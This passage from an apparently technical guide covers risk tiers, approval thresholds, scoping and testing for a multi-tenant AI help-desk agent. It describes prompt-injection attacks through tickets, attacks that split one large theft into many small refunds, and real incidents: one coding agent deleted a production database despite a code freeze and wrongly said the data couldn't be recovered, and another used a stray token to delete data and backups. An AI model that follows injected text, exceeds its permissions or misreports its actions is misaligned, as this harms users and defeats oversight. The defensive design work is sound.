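- How many people does it affect? A wrong entry in one customer's record is a nuisance, but the same error in 5,000 records could stop the business.
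- How sensitive are the data? A test result matters more than a delivery date.
- How much money moves?
- Does anything leave the tenant? Once a file reaches an outside address, the tenant can't control who reads it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, uses similar factors to judge how bad an error would be. It adds factors for how likely an error is, such as task complexity and the agent's exposure to outside text.

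No single answer settles the tier. An email is irreversible and leaves the tenant, but a delivery date sent to the customer who asked for it harms nobody. The help desk therefore writes its tiers for particular calls. In the "run" tier, the call executes and the system logs it. "Run and notify" also tells a named employee, who can reverse the action or investigate. "Wait" holds the call until a person decides, and "never" refuses it, whoever approves. These are the retailer's tiers for all 12 tools:

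| Tool | Run | Run and notify | Wait for approval | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | This customer's tickets | – | Another customer's ticket | – |
| set_priority | Any ticket | – | – | – |
| assign_ticket | Any ticket | – | – | – |
| read_invoice | This customer's invoices | – | Another customer's invoice | – |
| read_metrics | Any totals | – | – | – |
| search_customers | Up to 5 matches | 6 to 50 matches | 51 to 500 matches | More than 500 |
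| export_report | – | Totals, for the retailer's staff | Anything with customers' names | Names, to an outside address |
| update_customer | – | Name or notes | Email address or bank details | Many customers at once |
| send_email | – | A reply to this customer | Any other recipient | More than 100 recipients |
| issue_refund | – | Up to $200 | Above $200 | Above $5,000 |
| add_credit_note | – | Up to $200 | Above $200 | Above $5,000 |
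| close_account | – | – | One account | Several at once |

Any call that touches another tenant's data is also in the "never" tier.

Six of the 12 tools have entries in three or more columns, because the tier depends on the specific call and its arguments. A $20 refund and a $2,000 refund use the same tool, but only the $20 refund runs without approval. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy applies the same idea to commands. According to IMDA, a developer's standing permission to fetch a web page doesn't cover a similar command that also writes an unexpected file, so the agent has to ask again.

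Tiering by type of task is simpler but can hide serious cases. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of tickets alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Password resets are in the automated group because Dayos considers them minor and fully reversible. Most are, but a reset requested by an impostor gives them access to the account, and a second reset can't undo what they have already read.

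### Different thresholds for different tenants

The vendor sets a minimum tier for each call, and a tenant can raise it but not lower it:

```
run < notify < wait < never

tier(call) = the higher of platform_tier(call) and tenant_tier(call)
```

Suppose the platform requires a notice for every refund, approval above $500 and refusal above $5,000. The retailer wants approval above $200, a gym wants it above $50, and the clinic allows no refunds:

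| Refund | Platform minimum | Retailer | Gym | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Notify | Notify | Notify | Never |
| $150 | Notify | Notify | Wait | Never |
| $400 | Notify | Wait | Wait | Never |
| $2,000 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Never |
| $6,000 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

A tenant that set its threshold at $1,000 would still have to approve an $800 refund if the platform's threshold were below $800. If a wave of fraud began, the vendor could lower the platform's threshold to $100, and every tenant would get the extra check at once. The approver should be one of the tenant's employees, who can tell whether a refund makes sense.

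### Fixed rules, scores and models

The help desk's tiers are fixed rules, so they are consistent and anyone can read them. But they cover only the cases their author foresaw, and their cutoffs can separate actions that carry the same risk. For example, a $200 refund runs automatically, while a $200.01 refund needs human approval.

A numerical score seems to avoid the sharp edges by adding up several factors, but a low score on one factor can cancel out a high score on another. Suppose the help desk scores each of its five questions from 0 to 3 and requires approval at a total of 7:

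| Call | Undo | People | Data | Money | Leaves tenant | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer a receipt | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 | Waits |
| Close a customer's account for good | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Runs |

This order is backwards. Different weights would correct it for this pair but probably get another pair wrong, so a score still needs hard rules for the worst cases.

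A language model can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting. The model was given each tool's name, description and input format but not the arguments of any call, so it could not have distinguished a $20 refund from a $2,000 one. In a simulated ban on each category, the model missed 14% of the tools that belonged in the banned category and blocked 4% of those that didn't. Referring uncertain cases to a person cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When the model sorted ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs.

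A model that chooses an agent's permissions can remove ones the agent needs or leave unnecessary ones in place, and tuning the model to reduce one kind of error increases the other. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* compared two such models. The stricter one removed a permission the agent needed in 21% of tasks. The other did so in 11% but left more unnecessary permissions in place.

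IMDA prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions and recommends models for risks that rules can't describe, such as harmful content. The help desk could use both by letting a model raise the tier that the rules assign to a call but never lower it. If the model missed a risk, the tier set by the rules would still apply.

### Published schemes

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, recommends human approval for four kinds of action: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual actions, and any others that users choose to add. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Read literally, this would require approval for every help-desk reply and every $20 refund. The framework also allows approval thresholds based on amount, so the retailer's $200 limit is compatible with it, but the automatic replies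 depart from its recommendation.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, the agencies want human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. They also want requests to delete logs held until a person has reviewed them. This is useful because an attacker who can erase logs can hide their other actions.

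The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by the software security organisation OWASP (2025), lists threats such as tool misuse and abuse of identity and privilege, but it doesn't specify which risk tier an action such as a refund belongs in. Its principle of "least agency" is to give an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The ninth entry, described by Auth0, covers agents that manipulate people into unsafe actions. Companies that rely on human approval therefore have to consider that an agent may manipulate the approver.

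Vendors' schemes are closer to the help desk's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a choice between approving an action as proposed and taking over to change its details. The second option would suit the retailer, because Dana could correct a $250 refund to $220 instead of rejecting it and waiting for the agent to try again.

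### Harmless calls that add up to a leak

Suppose a customer of the retailer writes a ticket with hidden instructions to look up another customer, Mr Smith, and include his home address in the reply. The account agent makes three calls:

| Call | Tier | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket, for this customer's ticket | Run | Exposure to untrusted text |
| search_customers, with one match | Run | Access to private data |
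| send_email, to this customer | Run and notify | A way to send data out |

Every call gets the tier the table assigns it, but a stranger still receives Mr Smith's address. Checking the recipient doesn't help, because the attacker is the customer on the ticket. The danger comes from combining all three things in one job, so assigning tiers to tools one at a time can't reveal it.

Researchers have shown the same pattern in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on code projects. An ordinary-looking issue led an agent to fetch information from private repositories and publish it in public comments, according to ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*.

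Twelve tools can form 220 different groups of three, too many to review by hand. It is easier to label each tool by whether it brings in untrusted text, reads private data or sends something out, and have the enforcement point track which of these have happened during the job. Once a job has both untrusted text and private data, any call that sends something out would wait for human approval.

Like the similar ban in the scheme for borrowed permissions, that rule would hold up almost every reply the account agent writes. A narrower condition would be:

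```
an email to customer c runs without approval only if
every private record the agent has read in this job belongs to c
```

Mr Smith's record belongs to somebody else, so the email has to wait for human approval. The condition has to cover everything the agent has read, because nobody can tell reliably which parts the model used. The "way to send data out" must also include tools other than email. If customers can see the notes on their own accounts, the agent could leak the address by using update_customer to write it in those notes.

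Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that works in a similar way, described in the preprint *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. When an agent creates a file, the monitor records the origins of everything that went into it. In their example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A malicious note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the file's recorded origins show that its contents came from the raw invoices.

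On the paper's own benchmark, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block calls, the share of cases in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

### Fifty refunds of $200

Harm can also build up through repetition. An attacker who wants $10,000 from the retailer can't get it in one refund without approval, but 50 refunds of $200 each pass the limit on a single call. The retailer's policy also has a $1,000 daily total for unapproved refunds and refuses calls after the thirtieth in an hour. If the agent makes all 50 calls within an hour, one after another, this happens:

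| Calls | Running total without approval | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $200 to $1,000 | Run | $1,000 |
| 6 to 30 | Stays at $1,000 | Wait for approval | $5,000 |
| 31 to 50 | Stays at $1,000 | Refused | $4,000 |

The attacker gets $1,000 unless someone approves more. The help desk should show the 25 waiting refunds as one item with a total of $5,000, because a reviewer who sees them one at a time can miss the total, just as a limit on single calls doesn't account for it.

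A daily limit still has gaps. If it resets at midnight, the agent can refund $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. A limit on the total over the past 24 hours prevents that, but an attacker could still take $1,000 every day, or $30,000 in a month, so the retailer might add a monthly limit and a limit for each customer. Credit notes have to count towards the same limits. Similar limits can apply to reading, since an agent could copy the whole customer list through 5,000 single-customer searches, all within the "run" tier.

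Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named two main gaps in agent authorization: limits on accumulated actions, and enforcement while an agent is running.

A limit on the total is hard to enforce partly because it needs shared state, a record that every copy of the agent and every enforcement point reads and updates. If each session kept its own counter, an attacker could open 50 tickets and get $200 from each.

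Even a shared counter fails if two requests can read it before either updates it. Two $150 refunds could then take the retailer's total from $800 to $1,100 without approval. If each request then writes back $950, the counter is $150 too low, so the agents can refund another $50 without approval. If all 50 of the attacker's requests arrived at once at the start of the day, each would read $0 and the daily total would stop none of them.

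The solution is to check and update the total in one operation:

```
UPDATE refund_totals
SET    unapproved = unapproved + 200
WHERE  tenant = 'retailer'
AND    unapproved + 200 <= 1000
```

The database locks the retailer's row while it runs this command, so a second request waits for the new total. If the command changes no row, the refund needs approval. The lock adds a short delay, which matters little at one shop but more if the product runs in several regions that must share one total. The vendor could instead give each of two regions $500 of the retailer's $1,000 and accept that one may run out while the other has money left.

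### How carefully people review

The "wait" tier depends on how carefully people review requests, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

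In an experiment described in the same post, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to care than a developer whose files were at risk. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging real users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files.

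People outside software are not much stricter. Yan had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, including seven that the user had not asked for. Those who judged every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

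The gap between 40% and 67% is hard to interpret because some of those actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and the groups saw somewhat different sets of prompts. The 81% is more useful for the help desk. A tenant's administrator may feel cautious setting everything to "wait", but doing so leaves every decision to whoever is on duty.

Adding more approvals can therefore make a product less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer whose attention runs down. A guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can let more harm through than one that sends five, because the reviewer stops reading. This is a simulation, not a study of real reviewers, but the testers' falling refusal rate fits it. An attacker could also deliberately tire a reviewer with harmless requests before making a harmful one.

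### What a reviewer needs to see

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the volunteers saw:

| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
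| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts seems to have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the arranged version or the log. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

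The help desk's request for a $250 refund could look like this:

```
Refund:          $250 to the card that paid for order O-5602
Order:           $250 paid, nothing refunded so far
Why you see it:  the retailer's limit is $200
This customer:   third refund this month
Can be undone:   no
```

The enforcement point should write this from the company's own records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that reviewers usually see only what the agent chooses to show them, so a compromised agent could make its own request sound safe. The last line shows whether the action is recoverable, following a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a preprint on how software practitioners make permission decisions.

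That preprint also warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. The help desk shouldn't move a call to a lower tier just because Dana has approved it 20 times.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean the reviewers are careless or the agent is good, so the retailer could also occasionally plant an obviously wrong request, as Anthropic's vendor did, to see whether reviewers catch it.

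### The case for fewer prompts

Anthropic responded to these problems by asking people for approval less often. In August 2026 it began making a classifier the default in Claude Code for most paid plans. The classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and adding one of these testers as a second check would have caught about 5% of them.

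Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, says that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted.

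A classifier's success depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. An earlier version missed 17% of overreaching actions, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and SANS and AWS advise it for any action that could do serious harm.

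People also review better when the request deserves their attention. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Few companies seem to apply this. ITPro reported that in a survey of 800 IT leaders by JumpCloud, an identity software company, a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. Dropping prompts for routine commands is sensible, but high-risk actions are the ones that most need review.

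The retailer's 100 daily tickets produce 300 calls, three per ticket. Reviewing every call at 33 seconds each would take almost three hours a day, and the reviewer would soon stop reading them. If the tiers require review for only 5% of calls, it takes about eight minutes. When no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, so a refund request that nobody reviews should expire unpaid and go back to the retailer's staff.

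## What scoping does to the damage from a compromised or confused agent

Reviewers miss things and models follow bad instructions, so the help desk should assume that one of its agents will eventually go wrong and work out the damage in advance. The blast radius is easier to calculate as three sets:

```
data:          the records the agent can read or change
actions:       the calls it can make, with their arguments
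destinations:  the people, accounts and systems it can send
               data or money to
```

Each layer of policy removes something from at least one of these sets.

### A compromised billing agent at the retailer

Suppose a customer of the retailer hides instructions in a ticket and the billing agent follows them. In the first row of the table, all the agents share one credential with no limits. Each later row adds a layer of scoping. The figures, like the rest of the help desk example, are invented.

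| Limits in place | Customers' records | Tools | Refunds | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential only | 1,000,000 | 12 | No limit, from any tenant | Any email address or card |
| Plus tenant | 5,000 | 12 | No limit, from the retailer | Any email address or card |
| Plus agent | 5,000 | 4 | No limit, from the retailer | Any card, and anyone who gets a credit note |
| Plus workflow | 1 | 3 | One order, up to what the customer paid | The card that paid |
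| Plus risk tier | 1 | 3 | $200 a call and $1,000 a day without approval | The card that paid |

Tenant scope cuts the number of records the agent can reach by a factor of 200 but removes no tools. Agent scope doesn't cut the records further, but it removes eight tools, including send_email, which was the attacker's easiest way to get the records out. Workflow scope then reduces the customers the agent can reach from 5,000 to one. Because the attacker wrote the ticket, that customer is the attacker, who gains nothing by reading their own invoices. The attacker could still get an undeserved refund on their own order. If the order cost $800, workflow scope would allow a full refund, but the risk tier would hold it until somebody approved it.

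The reduction attributed to each layer depends partly on the order of the rows. If workflow scope came first, the number of records would fall from 1,000,000 to one in a single step, and tenant scope would seem to contribute nothing. But if a bug put the wrong customer number in the job record, tenant scope would still keep the mistake within the retailer's records.

The workflow row also describes a single job. An attacker who takes over the program that runs the agent, rather than just the model's input for one ticket, could misuse every job that arrives. At 100 tickets a day, that could expose 100 customers, and only the daily limit would keep unapproved refunds to $1,000. A team should therefore calculate the blast radius per job and per day.

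### The same agent with no attacker

Now suppose the retailer announces free delivery for members, and the billing agent wrongly applies the offer to everyone. It refunds a $30 delivery charge on every ticket it handles.

A confused agent is unlikely to email the customer list to a stranger, even if its credential allows that. The danger is that the same model may misread the same announcement in every job and repeat its mistake. At $30 per mistaken refund, the error would cost $3,000 on 100 tickets a day. Workflow scope doesn't stop these refunds, because each goes to the right customer's card and is smaller than the order. Each is also below the $200 limit. The limit on the daily total stops automatic refunds after 33, at $990.

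The other layers prevent different mistakes. Tenant scope stops an agent that confuses two tenants from giving the retailer's discount to the gym's members. Agent scope stops an agent from clearing a wrong balance by closing the customer's account and opening another.

A faulty model update could cause the same mistake at every tenant on the same day. If all 200 tenants had the retailer's limits, the combined loss could reach $200,000 a day even if every limit worked as intended. The vendor can set an alarm on the combined total. Unlike a shared cap, an alarm doesn't change any tenant's decisions.

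### Two deleted databases

Confused agents have already done serious damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to make changes.

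Tenant scope would not have prevented the deletion, because the data belonged to the customer the agent was working for. The agent's access needed to be limited by environment. The test and production versions of SaaStr's app used the same database, although SaaStr had assumed they were separate. If the agent's credential had opened only a development database, the same command would have destroyed test data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases after the incident.

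A workflow limit could also have stopped the deletion by withdrawing the agent's write access until Lemkin ended the freeze. SaaStr says Replit's design had no way to enforce that. Replit also promised a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code, but SaaStr doubts that this is a real freeze. Requiring approval for destructive commands would probably have worked too, if Lemkin had read the request carefully.

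Separate environments do not contain an agent that can find a key to another environment. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with a single command.

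The agent had run into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), by Railway, which hosted the database, describes the token as long-lived and account-wide. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion.

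Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API had no such delay. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the API now has the same window. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware, and SaaStr also recovered its data. An undo period can limit the damage even when every permission check has allowed the call.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. We can't calculate an accident rate from this count without also knowing how many jobs went well.

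The PocketOS case also shows that a calculation based only on the agent's intended credential can be far too low. The full blast radius includes whatever the agent can open with credentials it finds:

```
R(0)   = everything the agent's own credential opens
R(n+1) = R(n) ∪ everything opened by credentials found in R(n)
```

A team repeats the second line until it finds no new credentials. At PocketOS, the agent's task didn't involve the production database, but the agent could reach it in one step because a file it could access held the token.

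### Harm that stays within the rules

A policy restricts the calls an agent makes, so it can't detect a call the agent should have made but didn't. If the billing agent wrongly decides that a coat is past its return date, it refuses a refund the customer is owed, and no layer of policy catches the mistake. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards. At the help desk, customers should be able to contest an agent's failure to act too, by sending the ticket to an employee.

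An allowed message can also be false. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data, and SaaStr says this nearly prevented the recovery. No permission check would have blocked the statement, because answering the user was part of the agent's job. At the retailer, the account agent might promise a customer 90 days to return a coat when the shop allows 30. The email would pass every check on its recipient because it would go to the right person.

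Data can leak through a channel that the agent is supposed to use. The billing agent can't send email, but if a credit note has a description field that the customer can read, the agent could write another customer's address there. Even a refund of $20.47 can pass on two digits in its cents. Fixed descriptions and amounts calculated from the order would close these two channels. Workflow scope is more dependable because it gives the agent no other customer's data to leak.

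A fault in the enforcement point can remove the protections in several rows of the table at once. If one layer fails, the others still apply, but an attacker who bypasses the gateway escapes all of them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the traditional aim of keeping the trusted computing base small and predictable. This base is the set of parts that everything else relies on to work correctly. A single gateway fits that aim, but the help desk should still enforce a few limits elsewhere. Row-level security in the database would hold the agent to the retailer's 5,000 records even if the gateway failed, and the payment provider could cap refunds from the retailer's account.

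### The theft of Drift's tokens

An attacker who steals the product's stored credentials doesn't need to deceive an agent. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record's report on Salesloft's notice to customers. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took customers' tokens. When CyberScoop covered the notice, Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

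*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, found that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, which is an example of the second line of the formula. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

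Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually detailed account of a theft of its data. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking the system's limits. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

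Cloudflare says the exposure was limited to support cases, but its timeline also includes a query for the names and email addresses of up to 20 users. The attacker could evidently query more than cases, so the exposure may have been limited partly by what the attacker chose to target.

Scope clearly limited the thefts from email. The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but Larsen and colleagues say these could open only the specific mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Elastic, a search software company, found that the attack exposed one of its email accounts and did not affect its Salesforce system.

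An attacker tried to use a stolen token to enter the Salesforce system of Okta, the identity software company, but got nothing because the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta also recommends binding tokens to cryptographic keys. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that attackers used the same method again from late October, with tokens from another software company, Gainsight.

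If the help desk stored 200 tenants' tokens for their payment providers, it would be in Salesloft's position. Anyone who stole the tokens could call the providers directly, bypassing the help desk's policies. The limits therefore have to be set in the tokens or enforced by the services that accept them. Each provider should restrict the help desk's token to refunds, accept it only from the help desk's addresses and cap the amount per day.

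The providers can also limit how fast a credential reads records. At 30 customer records an hour, reading the retailer's 5,000 would take almost a week, which leaves far more time to notice the problem than three minutes does.

### Smaller losses and lost work

Scoping reduces the damage from an attack, but it doesn't make the first step less likely to succeed, because the model reads the same malicious ticket whatever its permissions are. Suppose attackers send the help desk 2,000 such tickets a year and one in 1,000 works. A filter that halved the success rate would leave one successful attack a year, which could still expose a million records if the agent used the shared credential. Scoping would leave two successful attacks, but each would get the attacker only a refund on their own order.

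Scoping makes particular harms less likely. Replit's separate databases make it much less likely that a bad command from its agent destroys live data, though they don't make the agent less prone to run one.

The objection that tight limits block useful work is harder to dismiss. A false refusal is a legitimate call that the system blocks, and even a low rate adds up:

```
false refusal rate   = legitimate calls refused / all legitimate calls

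tickets interrupted  = 1 − (1 − 0.01)³ ≈ 3%
                       (rate of 1%, three calls per ticket)
```

With 200 tenants and 100 tickets each, about 600 tickets a day would need an employee's help. At five minutes each, that is 50 hours of work.

The measured disruption to legitimate work varies widely by method. Progent caused almost none, while a model that chose permissions removed a necessary one in about a fifth of tasks. Cursor's count of interrupted chats comes from real use, but it includes actions that should have been blocked, so the rate of wrongly interrupted chats must be lower. None of these figures applies directly to a help desk with fixed workflows.

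The company can estimate its own rate of false refusals from its logs. If the system refuses a refund and an employee then makes the same refund by hand, the refusal was probably false. This method misses customers who give up before an employee sees the ticket.

Tenant scope should cause very few false refusals, because handling an ordinary ticket almost never requires another tenant's records. Agent scope should also cause few if the agents' jobs are distinct. Workflow limits will cause more, because real cases don't always fit the steps. The help desk can therefore enforce tenant and agent scope without exceptions and spend its effort on adjusting the workflow limits.

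Some limits also take a lot of work to set up. To restrict Salesforce to approved addresses, Okta had to route all its employees through a private network, and Okta says many software vendors don't offer the restriction. CyberScoop reports that many companies skip this restriction for connections between programs because the work is manual and needs help from every vendor.

Refusals can even cause harm. The PocketOS agent looked for another token after a credential problem, much as agents in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* turned to more powerful tools after an error. A tight limit is safest when the agent cannot reach other credentials and the refusal includes an instruction to pass the job to a person.

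### Testing with planted records

The company can check its calculated blast radius against the real product. It creates two test tenants, North and South, and fills both with invented customers. Every record at South contains a unique marker, such as an email address. If a South marker turns up in anything North's agents receive or send, the separation between tenants has failed.

1. Plant markers everywhere the product keeps tenants' data, including customer records, tickets, invoices, the search index and the agents' notes.
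2. Confirm that South's own agents can find the markers. Without this step, a broken search would look like perfect separation.
3. Replace the model in North's billing agent with a script that tries every tool with South's customer names, ticket numbers and order numbers.
4. Put the real model back and give it tickets with hidden instructions to fetch South's records.
5. Search the tool results, the model's input and all outgoing messages for the markers. Compare South's records with a copy made before the test, to find any changes.

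The script measures what a fully compromised agent could do, including calls that a particular model might never make. The test with the real model measures how often the model follows the attacker's instructions, which is useful but can't establish the blast radius.

Some leaks appear only under certain conditions. South's planted tickets should closely resemble North's, so that a search without a tenant filter would rank them highly. To test the cache, South's agent should run a query and North's should then repeat it. To test reused database connections, the two tenants should alternate requests. If one request in 200 picked up the wrong tenant at random, 300 requests would have a 78% chance of revealing the fault, and 1,000 would have a 99% chance.

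The same method tests the narrower limits within North. In a refund job, the script should be able to read only one customer's marker and use only three tools. With the payment provider in test mode and several refund jobs open, five refunds of $200 should run and a sixth should wait. Any other result means the policy or the calculation is wrong. A clean result covers only the routes the team tried, so each new tool or data store needs its own markers.

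Planted credentials can test the rest of the blast radius. The team puts one fake key in a ticket and another on the machine that runs the agents. Neither key grants any access, but any attempt to use one raises an alarm. The keys can stay in place after the test to detect real attackers. In the Drift case, the attacker used a scanning tool to check whether a Cloudflare token worked, and that kind of check on a planted key would have raised an alarm.

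## Writing, testing and revoking policies for many tenants

A passed test with planted records covers only the policies in force that day. If each of the help desk's 200 tenants changes its rules once a month, that makes about seven changes a day, and any of them could undo a limit that the tests confirmed.

### Who may edit each layer

| Layer | Who writes it | Limit on the writer |
|---|---|---|
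| Global | The company's security team | A second team member approves each change |
| Tenant | The tenant's administrator | Only that tenant's rules, within the ceiling |
| Agent | The agent's developer | The security team approves every added tool |
| Workflow | The team that designs the workflow | The security team approves every added tool or looser condition |
| User | The company's security team | A second team member approves each change |
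| Risk tier | The security team sets the minimum | A tenant's administrator may only raise it |

The right to edit a policy is itself a permission, so the policy store should take the administrator's tenant from the login token. If administrators could enter the tenant's name in a form, someone at a retailer could edit a clinic's rules.

AgentCore's administrative permissions allow a similar division. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, groups them into managing policy engines, writing policies, generating policies from plain language, and attaching an engine to a gateway. The help desk could let developers write policies but allow only the security team to attach an engine. Whoever attaches an engine also chooses whether it blocks calls or only logs them, so that permission needs the most protection.

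No agent should have any of these rights. If an attacker used a malicious ticket to take over a billing agent that could edit the retailer's policy, the attacker could make it raise the approval threshold from $200 to the platform's $500 and remove the daily total. The retailer's limits would then not constrain the compromised agent. An agent may still suggest a change, as long as a person with the right to make that change reviews it before it takes effect.

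Text that an agent reads must not change policy either. A ticket that states a new refund limit is only a customer's message, even if it looks like an official notice. Indirect changes are easier to miss. For example, if a rule lets the account agent email any address in the customer's record, and the agent can also change that address, it can give itself permission to email a stranger. This is one reason the retailer's tiers require approval for address changes. Similarly, a supplier's document can influence policy if an administrator pastes it into a policy generator.

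### Templates and exceptions

Most tenants want the same kinds of rules with different numbers. A template keeps the logic in one place and leaves blanks for each tenant's values:

```
template:  refund-terms, version 3
refuse     if amount > order.refundable
ask        if amount > {approval_above}
           or unapproved_today + amount > {daily_total}

retailer:  approval_above = 200    daily_total = 1000
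gym:       approval_above = 50     daily_total = 300
```

The administrator fills in two numbers, and the product adds the tenant's identifier from the login, so the administrator can't forget to restrict the rule to that tenant. The product should reject values above the ceiling and treat a blank as zero, so that an unfinished form doesn't grant unlimited permission.

An error in a policy template reaches every tenant that uses it. Each tenant's object should therefore record the template's version, and the company should release new versions in stages.

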